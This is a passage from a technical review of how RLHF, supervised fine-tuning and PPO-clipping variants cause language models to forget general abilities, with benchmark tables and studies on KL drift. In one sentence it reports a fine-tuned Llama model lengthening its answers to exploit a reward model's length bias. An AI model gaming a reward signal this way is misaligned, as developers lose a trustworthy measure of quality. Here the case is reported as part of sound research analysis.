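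On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team also tried different weights (γ) for the pretraining gradients. The declines in SQuAD and DROP scores disappeared once γ reached about 20, but higher values lowered the reward. The pretraining gradients were less effective at preventing these declines in longer training. When the team doubled the number of answers to 512,000, both scores started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below.

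"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested the KL penalty on the same small model, as an alternative to mixing in pretraining data. The penalty's coefficient was raised to as much as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and distance was measured from the pretrained GPT-3 instead of the supervised model. The losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward dropped sharply.

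Clipping and the KL penalty act only on answers to the alignment prompts. About 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, so they acted on little French text. Web text covers far more of what the model learned in pretraining, and including it in training directly trains the model to keep predicting that text well.

Ouyang and colleagues consider InstructGPT good news for alignment, because developers may not adopt a technique that causes large losses in general ability. They also acknowledge that mixing in pretraining data didn't remove all the losses and could bring back unwanted behaviour found in web text. On TruthfulQA, for instance, 69% of answers were true and informative with the pretraining data, compared with 75% without it.

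### Do larger models lose less?

Early work at Anthropic suggested that alignment reduces performance mostly in small models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) placed a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before programming problems. Small models wrote noticeably worse Python with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the small models hadn't forgotten anything and were probably confused by the extra text.

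The researchers also trained models to behave as if the prompt were present, a method called context distillation. Both the prompt and the distillation slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the drop didn't depend much on model size.

Anthropic's next study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), did use reinforcement learning. It reports severe losses across many tests for smaller models, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests and held steady on few-shot ones. The same training made models already fine-tuned on code better at programming, presumably because they followed instructions better.

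InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern, because its largest model lost the most on both few-shot SQuAD and few-shot translation. On SQuAD, the models trained with plain PPO, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, scored about 11, 10 and 18 points lower than GPT-3 models of the same size. On translation, they scored about 10, 6 and 13 points lower. The two companies used different data, fine-tuning and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ, but size alone clearly doesn't protect a model from forgetting.

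Later evidence is also mixed. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which a model loses its alignment through later training. They used GRPO to train models of up to 32 billion parameters for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness. But a comparison of seven models with up to 80 billion parameters, described below, found no consistent link between size and forgetting.

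### Losses after supervised fine-tuning

Studies that use the fine-tuned model as the baseline show more clearly what reward training does by itself. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions and then aligned it with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the team fine-tuned the model on those answers.

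As the reward rose over ten rounds of rejection sampling, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Rejection sampling has no probability ratio to clip, so a badly chosen ε can't be the only cause of this kind of loss. The loss also grew gradually, without any single disastrous update.

PPO also caused forgetting in the same model, and a stronger KL penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, caused less forgetting than the other methods.

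A recent experiment with clipping shows how uneven the losses can be. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* reports scores for a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, before and after clipped reinforcement learning against a reward model. The algorithm, RLOO, uses no value model and instead compares each answer's reward with that of another answer to the same prompt. The scores in the table are percentages.

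| Test | Before | After, with KL penalty | After, without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 52.5 | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| HellaSwag | 58.4 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 71.9 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 81.3 | 68.3 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.1 | 39.2 | 40.6 |
| Average of the six tests above | 60.3 | 53.1 | 50.5 |
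| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 |

Each Winogrande question has two options, so the model ended up doing little better than guessing. Yet its MMLU score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. The KL penalty made little difference to the Winogrande score, but the GSM8K score rose by 5 points with the penalty and fell by 8 without it.

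These figures come from a single model trained with one library's default settings, so other projects may lose much less. The model's answers grew longer as its reward rose, a sign that it was exploiting the reward model's bias toward long answers. Some of the loss may therefore come from the behavior the reward encouraged.

Other experiments support the idea that the choice of reward affects how much ability is lost. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares PPO models trained with different hand-designed rewards on SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks. Some scored well below the supervised model they started from. The loss was smaller when the reward took account of an answer's relevance and treated different types of question differently.

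The same kind of alignment can also affect two models very differently. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an added layer that learns from a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and users can adjust the layer's strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 reduced the score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, from 57.0 to 54.7 for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and from 82.2 to 65.5 for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. Factual knowledge seems to have remained almost intact, since MMLU scores changed by about 2 points or less in both models and TruthfulQA scores rose by 5 to 7 points.

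### Supervised fine-tuning often costs more

The largest losses in recent comparisons come from supervised fine-tuning. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) took seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and trained them further on legal or medical material mixed with general data. In a comparison that controlled for differences in the data, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7% relative to the original models, compared with less than 3% for DPO. GRPO, tested on the medium-sized models, caused about as much forgetting on average as DPO, but some models became noticeably worse at following instructions and required formats.

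The average includes changes that aren't usually considered losses of ability. Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift as forgetting, including shorter answers and fewer bullet points. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, Gemma models became 39% less wordy, which some users might prefer.

But the models also lost real skills. After supervised fine-tuning, scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming tests fell by 11.3% for the Gemma models and 4.3% for the Llama models, mostly because they got worse at mathematics and code. The Qwen models' scores stayed about the same. Performance in languages other than English fell the most, by 29.4% for Llama after supervised fine-tuning and by around 9% in the worst cases after DPO. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slightly on a harder version of MMLU, but its scores on the multilingual tests fell by 16.4%.

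Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning restored some of the lost performance. The Llama models' loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. This suggests that the models had retained much of the ability even though their outputs did not show it, as in the recovery experiments with invented biographies.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports that standard supervised fine-tuning severely reduced performance on mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science questions. A version that limits the supervised updates largely preserved these abilities, including when DPO followed. Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, probably in part because it trains on the model's own answers, but Llama 3's results after RLOO show that it can still cause considerable forgetting.

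### Finished models before and after training

Most of these experiments are small compared with the training companies do when they develop a model. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 released models with the versions their developers trained them from. It found much less forgetting than earlier research on training models in stages would suggest.

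They followed individual questions, because averages can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly both before and after training. It may have lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 others. Some of these changes are due to guessing, so the team subtracts an estimate of

chance losses = (error rate before ÷ (number of options − 1)) × error rate after

In this example, that is (0.3 ÷ 3) × 0.3, or 3%, which leaves 7% as forgetting.

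Measured this way, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge, and it improved performance in mathematics. Training pretrained models to reason at length caused similar forgetting and larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less. Harmon and colleagues grouped supervised and reinforcement learning together for the reasoning models because the results looked similar, so their figures don't show how much PPO or GRPO contributed.

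The gains probably overstate how much the models learned. A pretrained model may encode an answer but fail to give it in response to a plain question, and instruction tuning makes that knowledge easier to elicit.

Measured losses of ability can be misleading in the same way. Some models trained heavily on code put their answers inside Python programs, or wrote a number when the test required the letter of an option. A mathematics model trained with GRPO seemed to forget a great deal across many subjects, but many of its answers ignored the instructions, and some contained random text in several languages. It had become less useful for general questions, but its score doesn't measure how many facts it had lost.

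At the other extreme, INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, showed almost no forgetting. It also barely improved, even at the mathematics it was trained to do. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training had barely changed the model.

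## What predicts how much a model forgets?

How much a model forgets seems to be more closely related to its total drift from its starting point than to the size of any single update. The main study found that KL divergence from the starting model predicted forgetting across hundreds of training runs. Later studies found a weaker relationship or, in a few cases, the opposite one, and none of them compared clipping ranges.

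### Drift and forgetting in a language model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied why reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters using each method, in separate runs for mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For the supervised runs in mathematics and chemistry, they collected correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

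A method can seem to forget little because it learned little. The team therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping general abilities. They measured forgetting on six general benchmarks: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, Winogrande and HumanEval. As GRPO improved on the new task, its general scores barely changed. Supervised models that reached the same accuracy on the new task lost much more, especially in mathematics. The result was similar for a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

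The team then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was

average over new-task prompts of KL(starting model ‖ trained model)

Developers can measure this without testing any old abilities. A quadratic curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models (R² = 0.71).

### A smaller test with images

Language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also used a three-layer network. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it only on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways.

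With about 500 results per method, the R² rose to 0.96, and a single curve fitted both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model to the trained model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from the trained model to the starting model | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
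| Size of the change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

*CFA* (2026), which proposes a method to counter forgetting in models that handle images and text, likewise found that forgetting tracks changes in a model's outputs, not the size of the change in its weights.

The highest learning rate in the image experiment was more than 300 times the lowest, so the runs took steps of very different sizes. The total KL divergence still predicted forgetting almost perfectly, which is the best evidence that total drift matters more than the size of individual steps.

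However, training steps that changed the KL divergence more also tended to point further in the direction that would most increase errors on clothing. The team tested this only on the image task, and the result doesn't settle whether one large step does more damage than ten small ones that cover the same distance.

### The "oracle" data

If drift causes forgetting, a model should also forget little under supervised fine-tuning when the training examples keep it close to its starting point. The team could test this on the image task, which was simple enough for them to calculate the set of labels that was always correct and required the least change to the model. They called these labels the oracle distribution.

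Suppose the network sees a 4 and starts with the probabilities in the table. The oracle removes the odd labels and keeps the even ones in their original proportions. One of the ordinary supervised runs instead labelled every even digit 0.

| Label | Starting probability | Oracle | Every even digit labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
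| 6 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| All odd labels together | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of labels are fully correct, but the KL divergence from the target to the starting probabilities is 0.51 for the oracle labels and 2.30 for the other set. Supervised fine-tuning on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as that network. At least on this task, then, forgetting depends on which of the many correct solutions the model learns, rather than on whether it is trained with reinforcement learning.

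Nobody can calculate an oracle for most language tasks, because a question has too many acceptable answers to list.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favours nearby solutions because the model learns from its own answers:

1. The model writes answers, and the reward separates the correct ones from the wrong ones.
2. The correct answers keep their relative frequencies. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence to the current policy, just as the oracle labels do in the table.
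3. Training moves the model towards this distribution, and the model then writes new answers from its new position.

Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers the examples contain, even if the model would almost never have written them.

The team proves that, with a reward of 0 or 1, this process ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting point. The proof requires each step to reach its target almost exactly, and it assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies that generally excludes neural networks. It also measures closeness by the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting model, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the image task. Real training probably ends near the closest solution without reaching it, which would explain why the oracle data did better.

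### Old peaks and new peaks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found broadly the same result in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU questions or number puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks as well as on mathematics and safety. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

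| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

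These results are surprising from one theoretical point of view, in which reinforcement learning might be expected to make a model lose old abilities more readily than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the target to the model (forward KL), which heavily penalises a model for missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from the model to the target (reverse KL), which allows the model to cover only one part of the target.

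Chen and colleagues resolve this with a one-dimensional simulation. The target has an old peak, or mode, for existing knowledge and a new one for the new task. They trained the model until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 out of a possible 1.

A model with only one peak has to leave the old position to reach the new one. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the theory suggests. But when the model had two peaks, reverse KL moved the second peak to the new position and left the first almost unchanged, whereas forward KL also drew probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap.

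A language model can give many kinds of answer, so the version with two peaks is probably the better comparison. But the simulation is only an analogy, and reverse KL also began to forget when the new peak was further away. The target matters too. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that in one comparison of this kind, the forward objective fitted only new data, while the reverse objective fitted a mixture that included old behaviour. In Chen's simulation, the forward version likewise trained only on samples from the new peak.

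### Which part of reinforcement learning prevents forgetting?

Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning leads to less forgetting, but they credit a different cause. Chen and colleagues say that Lai's team attributes it to how the algorithm calculates advantages, which implicitly restrains updates. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the proposed cause as learning from wrong answers as well as right ones.

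Both teams tested these explanations by removing the proposed cause. Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE without an advantage estimate. Models trained this way learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot similarly little in most cases, although Llama 8B lost 7.7 points after training on instructions, compared with 3.4 under GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on chemistry questions with a method that ignored wrong answers, and the results were much like GRPO's. A method that used wrong answers from another model, and no fresh answers from the model being trained, caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. These experiments suggest that training on the model's own answers is the main reason it forgets less.

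The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference either. Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO and got a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except in instruction-tuned Llama models.

Training a model on its own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting if the answers come from an earlier version of the model. Chen and colleagues had each model generate all its answers before fine-tuning, up to five per prompt, and then trained it on the correct ones. After training on MMLU questions, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from a larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

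This is hard to reconcile with the argument in *RL's Razor*, since a model's own correct answers should be the closest correct solution. The reason is probably that five answers are a poor sample of what the model could have written, and repeated training on them makes those answers far too likely. The measured drift fits this explanation, with a KL divergence of 39.3 for this run and 4.1 for GRPO. Forgetting was mild or absent when the team collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

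Training on fresh answers can still cause heavy forgetting if the training signal is bad. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra information, such as feedback, and acts as a teacher for every token the model writes. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With a fixed teacher, the mathematics score reached 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end, and the tool-use score ended at 9.9%. When they kept updating the teacher, the model collapsed after the third stage. Models trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the weights and the answers more than GRPO did, so drift may explain this failure too.

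### How much drift can a model tolerate?

Sabbaghi and colleagues also fine-tuned their safety-trained models on school mathematics, using a wide range of settings and no explicit limit on KL divergence. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew. Most runs stayed within 0.3 per token, and helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models around that value. When they tried a further 48 settings on one Mistral model, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3.

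A KL divergence of 0.3 per token means the tokens the new model writes are typically about 35% more likely under the new model than under the old one (e^0.3 ≈ 1.35). The 0.3 figure is a useful warning sign, but it comes from supervised fine-tuning after alignment, so it may not apply to the loss of pretrained abilities during PPO.

The same drift can also do different amounts of damage, depending on how the model learned the ability in the first place. Sabbaghi and colleagues developed a variant of GRPO called Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), which prepares a model for later training. It considers all the policies within a set KL distance and maximises the reward of the worst one. In practice, it replaces the average reward with

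−λ × log(average of e^(−reward/λ))

where a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one policy always earns 0.7, and another earns 1 in 80% of its answers and 0 in the rest. The average reward favours the second policy, 0.8 to 0.7. With λ at 0.2, FRPO scores the second policy at only 0.32 and prefers the consistent one.

When the team later fine-tuned the models on general instructions, GRPO models were safer at first, but FRPO models kept more of their safety as the KL divergence grew. In another test, the team trained models on mathematics with either GRPO or FRPO, then gave them supervised training in programming. The programming training lowered mathematics accuracy from 73.0% to 42.3% in the GRPO model, but only to 64.5% in the FRPO model with the best λ. Both reached about 62% on the programming test. KL divergence alone therefore can't predict forgetting across models with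 different training histories.

In Sabbaghi and colleagues' school-mathematics runs, larger models forgot less even at the same KL divergence. But Shenfeld and colleagues saw no benefit from size when they repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared models at the same accuracy on the new task, not the same KL divergence, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that forgetting seemed to worsen with size under LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

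### Later tests of the drift account

Some later work agrees with *RL's Razor*. *GFT* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning produced the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting, while GRPO produced little of either. In *Simple Recipe Works*, a 2026 paper on robot-control models, training on one task after another caused little forgetting with reinforcement learning and a lot with supervised fine-tuning. These results support the pattern that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they don't test whether drift explains it.

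Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks. Raw KL values are hard to compare between tasks. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO on number puzzles produced a KL divergence of 70.6 and no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning on MMLU produced a KL divergence of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points.

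*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports an even weaker link in models taught new facts from documents. Correlations between KL divergence on the new material and losses in mathematics or instruction following ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. A negative correlation means the models that drifted further lost less. Each correlation is based on only a handful of training methods, none of them reinforcement learning, so this is weak evidence against the drift account.

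They also found that the abilities that had improved most in earlier post-training, such as mathematics, programming and instruction following, declined most. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. This may be more useful than their other finding, because a single KL figure can't show which abilities are at risk.

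In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found a case where the model with the larger KL divergence forgot less. They trained the same kind of 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and examined its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. After two passes through the data, the reinforcement-learning model still used 72.5% of the heads that had mattered for the task in the original model, compared with 59.0% for the supervised model. This result complicates the account in *RL's Razor* but doesn't directly contradict it, because they measured KL divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and reinforcement learning started from the supervised model.

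It matters where developers measure drift. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five tasks that combine images and text, one after another. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the model's accuracy on these tasks averaged 59.3% just after it learned each one and 48.5% after it had trained on all five. Its average on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered that average further, to 44.9%.

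They argue that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. For the old task itself, they prove that

change in average reward ≤ B × √(H × KL ÷ 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.0002 limits the change to 0.1. At 0.3 the limit is 3.9, which guarantees nothing. The bound is a good reason to measure drift on old tasks, but developers can't do this for every ability a pretrained model has.

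The order of updates can also affect forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six experiments. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best success rate on each problem and its current rate, averaged over the problems. For a Llama model learning to program, the gap was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The problems came from the subject the model was learning, so the gap doesn't measure the loss of general abilities. The two versions may also have drifted by different amounts.

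### What this means for the clipping range

If total drift determines forgetting, the clipping range can affect forgetting only by changing how far the model has drifted by the end of a run. Since the range moves with every batch, a small ε may only delay that drift.

A smaller ε could therefore reduce forgetting in a run that stops after a fixed number of batches, if clipping happens often enough to slow the model's drift. If developers instead train until the model reaches a certain reward, it may end up just as far from its starting point as it would with a larger ε. A small ε could also help by preventing a rare, very large update that would cause much of a run's drift at once.

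Low forgetting doesn't seem to require clipping. Chen and colleagues updated each model as soon as it had written a group of answers, so clipping had no effect. Their GRPO models still forgot very little in most cases, even without a KL penalty.

The evidence that drift causes forgetting is mostly correlational. Language models with a larger KL divergence also differed in their training data, algorithm or learning rate, any of which might lead to forgetting without drift being the cause. The oracle experiment comes closest to a causal test, because the team chose labels that required less drift, but it used a tiny image network. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

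A direct test of the clipping range would compare runs that differ only in ε and reach the same reward, measuring each run's drift and general abilities. If a smaller ε reduced forgetting even when the drift was the same, the size of single updates would affect forgetting independently of drift.

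## What happens when the clipping range is narrowed, widened or replaced?

Raising the upper limit of the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.28 usually improves a language model's mathematics scores, and several newer methods give rare tokens a far wider clipping range than that. The published scores don't cover limits below 0.2, and none of these experiments tested general abilities at different clipping ranges. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which replacing clipping with a penalty reduced the average loss of general abilities by about two-thirds.

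### Raising the upper limit

DAPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025), a variant of GRPO, keeps the lower side of the clipping range at 0.2 but raises the upper side to 0.28. This change, called Clip-Higher, lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, so the model keeps trying different ways of solving a problem.

Two teams compared Clip-Higher with symmetric clipping while testing their own replacements. Li, Wang and colleagues (BandPO) trained the first four models in the table, and Li, Wu and colleagues (EPIC) trained the last. The scores are average percent accuracy on competition mathematics.

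| Model | Upper limit 0.2 | Upper limit 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3 billion | 17.6 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 44.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-Base, mixture of experts, 30 billion | 28.7 | 35.5 |

The higher limit helped four of the five models. The smallest model was less stable with the narrower, symmetric range, collapsing around step 340 in repeated runs. Li, Wang and colleagues don't state the width of their symmetric range, but it is probably 0.2, the value they use for the lower side elsewhere.

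DAPO's other features may explain part of the large gain in the last row. When Li, Wu and colleagues changed only GRPO's upper limit, the model scored 34.0, still 5 points above the symmetric version. They took eight gradient steps per batch, compared with four in the BandPO experiments, which gave clipping more chances to take effect. They also report each run's best checkpoint on the same tests, so a run could collapse after its peak and still score well.

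Qi and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model with a lower limit of 0.2 and several upper limits. The learning curves varied noticeably with the upper limit, so scores are sensitive to ε in this kind of training. The comparison doesn't include a narrower lower limit.

### Why a tight upper limit reduces variety

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, argue that Clip-Higher gives most of the extra room to the wrong tokens, those that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 under the old limit and 0.0128 under the new one, a difference of 0.0008. For a token at 0.80, the limit rises from 0.96 to 1, a difference of 0.04, which is 50 times as large. They conclude that Clip-Higher could even reduce variety by making it easier for the model to settle on tokens that are already likely.

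Measurements of entropy suggest that Clip-Higher helps anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the entropy of their 3-billion-parameter model collapsed early under symmetric clipping, ending near 0.02. With Clip-Higher it stayed about as stable as with BandPO, where it ended near 0.2. The small gains for rare tokens may matter because they compound. If a token reaches the upper clipping limit on every batch, its probability takes 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.50 when the limit is 0.2, but only 16 when it is 0.28.

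The two sides of the range affect entropy in opposite ways. The upper limit stops rewarded tokens from becoming even more likely, and unlikely tokens reach it most easily, so it tends to lower entropy. The lower limit stops penalised tokens from becoming even less likely, which keeps alternatives available and tends to raise entropy. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, the upper limit has the stronger effect when the range is symmetric, so entropy falls even if the rewards are random.

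In the BandPO experiments, about 20% of clipped tokens had a probability below 0.2 and had hit the upper limit. Under symmetric clipping, this share reached 60% in the first 50 steps, as entropy was collapsing.

But more entropy isn't always better. In five larger experiments by Qi and colleagues, GRPO with a raised upper limit produced excessively high entropy and scored below their method. When Lian added an entropy bonus to PPO, the policy moved further and clipping affected more tokens, but accuracy fell.

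### Removing the limits for rare tokens

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and it learned faster when they removed clipping for tokens to which the old policy gave a probability below 0.1. To find out which limit had slowed learning, they also tried removing only the upper or only the lower one for these tokens.

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Learning speed | Entropy |
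|---|---|---|
| Upper | little improvement | stays high |
| Lower | much faster at first, but the reward later drops | collapses |
| Both | fast and stable | no collapse |

Removing the lower limit sped up learning more than removing the upper one, which is surprising given the reasoning behind DAPO. A plausible explanation is that the model learns quickly by abandoning bad continuations. Without a lower limit, the probability of a rare token that appears in wrong answers can fall almost to zero during training on a single batch. The model then hardly ever samples the token again, so it has little chance to learn that the token is useful elsewhere. Removing the upper limit as well lets useful rare tokens gain probability quickly, which seems to offset this loss of variety.

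Qi and colleagues also made two lists of the tokens that clipping affected most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. The lists included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "However", which often begin a new step in an argument. They conclude that clipping interferes with tokens that matter for reasoning. But the counts don't show that clipping affects these tokens more than others, because they are common in any mathematical solution, and "the" is also near the top of both lists. The learning-speed test is better evidence, though it used only one small model.

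### Limits that depend on a token's probability

DPPO, Qi and colleagues' replacement for clipping, removes a token's gradient when the probability distribution has moved too far and the gradient would move it further. Measuring the change over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO usually treats the distribution as having two outcomes, the sampled token and all other tokens. One version limits the change in the sampled token's probability, typically to 0.2. Another limits the KL divergence between the two-outcome distributions to 0.05.

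BandPO limits the KL divergence of the full distribution and calculates how far one token's probability could move within that limit. The probability can move furthest when the probabilities of all other tokens scale by the same factor, so this calculation also reduces to two outcomes: the token is sampled or it isn't. With the same KL limit, BandPO and the KL version of DPPO therefore cut off the gradient at the same probabilities.

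Cai and colleagues' method, RIPO, uses a simpler rule. It replaces ε with √(δ ÷ the token's old probability), where δ is a constant, so more likely tokens have a narrower range.

The table shows how far a token's probability can move under each rule before its gradient vanishes.

| Rule | Old probability 0.01 | Old probability 0.80 | Old probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.009–0.011 | 0.72–0.88 | 0.89–1 |
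| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.008–0.012 | 0.64–0.96 | 0.79–1 |
| Clip-Higher, 0.2 and 0.28 | 0.008–0.013 | 0.64–1 | 0.79–1 |
| RIPO, δ = 0.02 | 0–0.024 | 0.67–0.93 | 0.85–1 |
| DPPO, change of at most 0.2 | 0–0.21 | 0.60–1 | 0.79–1 |
| BandPO or DPPO, KL of at most 0.05 | 0–0.078 | 0.66–0.90 | 0.92–1 |

The KL rule in the last row limits changes to a nearly certain token's probability more tightly than clipping with an ε of 0.1, yet it lets a rare token become almost eight times as likely. A developer who wants a small ε to protect tokens the model is almost sure about could use a KL limit instead and still let the model learn rare tokens quickly. Neither the BandPO paper nor the DPPO paper tests whether a KL limit preserves knowledge.

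#### How well the probability-based limits work

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO and another method, CISPO, in five larger mathematics experiments. Four used versions of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and one used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO had a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.27. DPPO trained stably in all five and finished with better scores, while GRPO collapsed in one.

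The team attributes DPPO's advantage partly to ordinary clipping letting likely tokens move too far. That can't fully explain the advantage of the version that limits the change in probability to 0.2. With an ε of 0.2, ordinary clipping stops lowering a penalised token's probability once it has fallen by a fifth, which is never more than 0.2. This version of DPPO therefore never stops the fall sooner, and for most tokens it stops it much later. Its stability may come from better handling of rare tokens, whose ratios are the noisiest.

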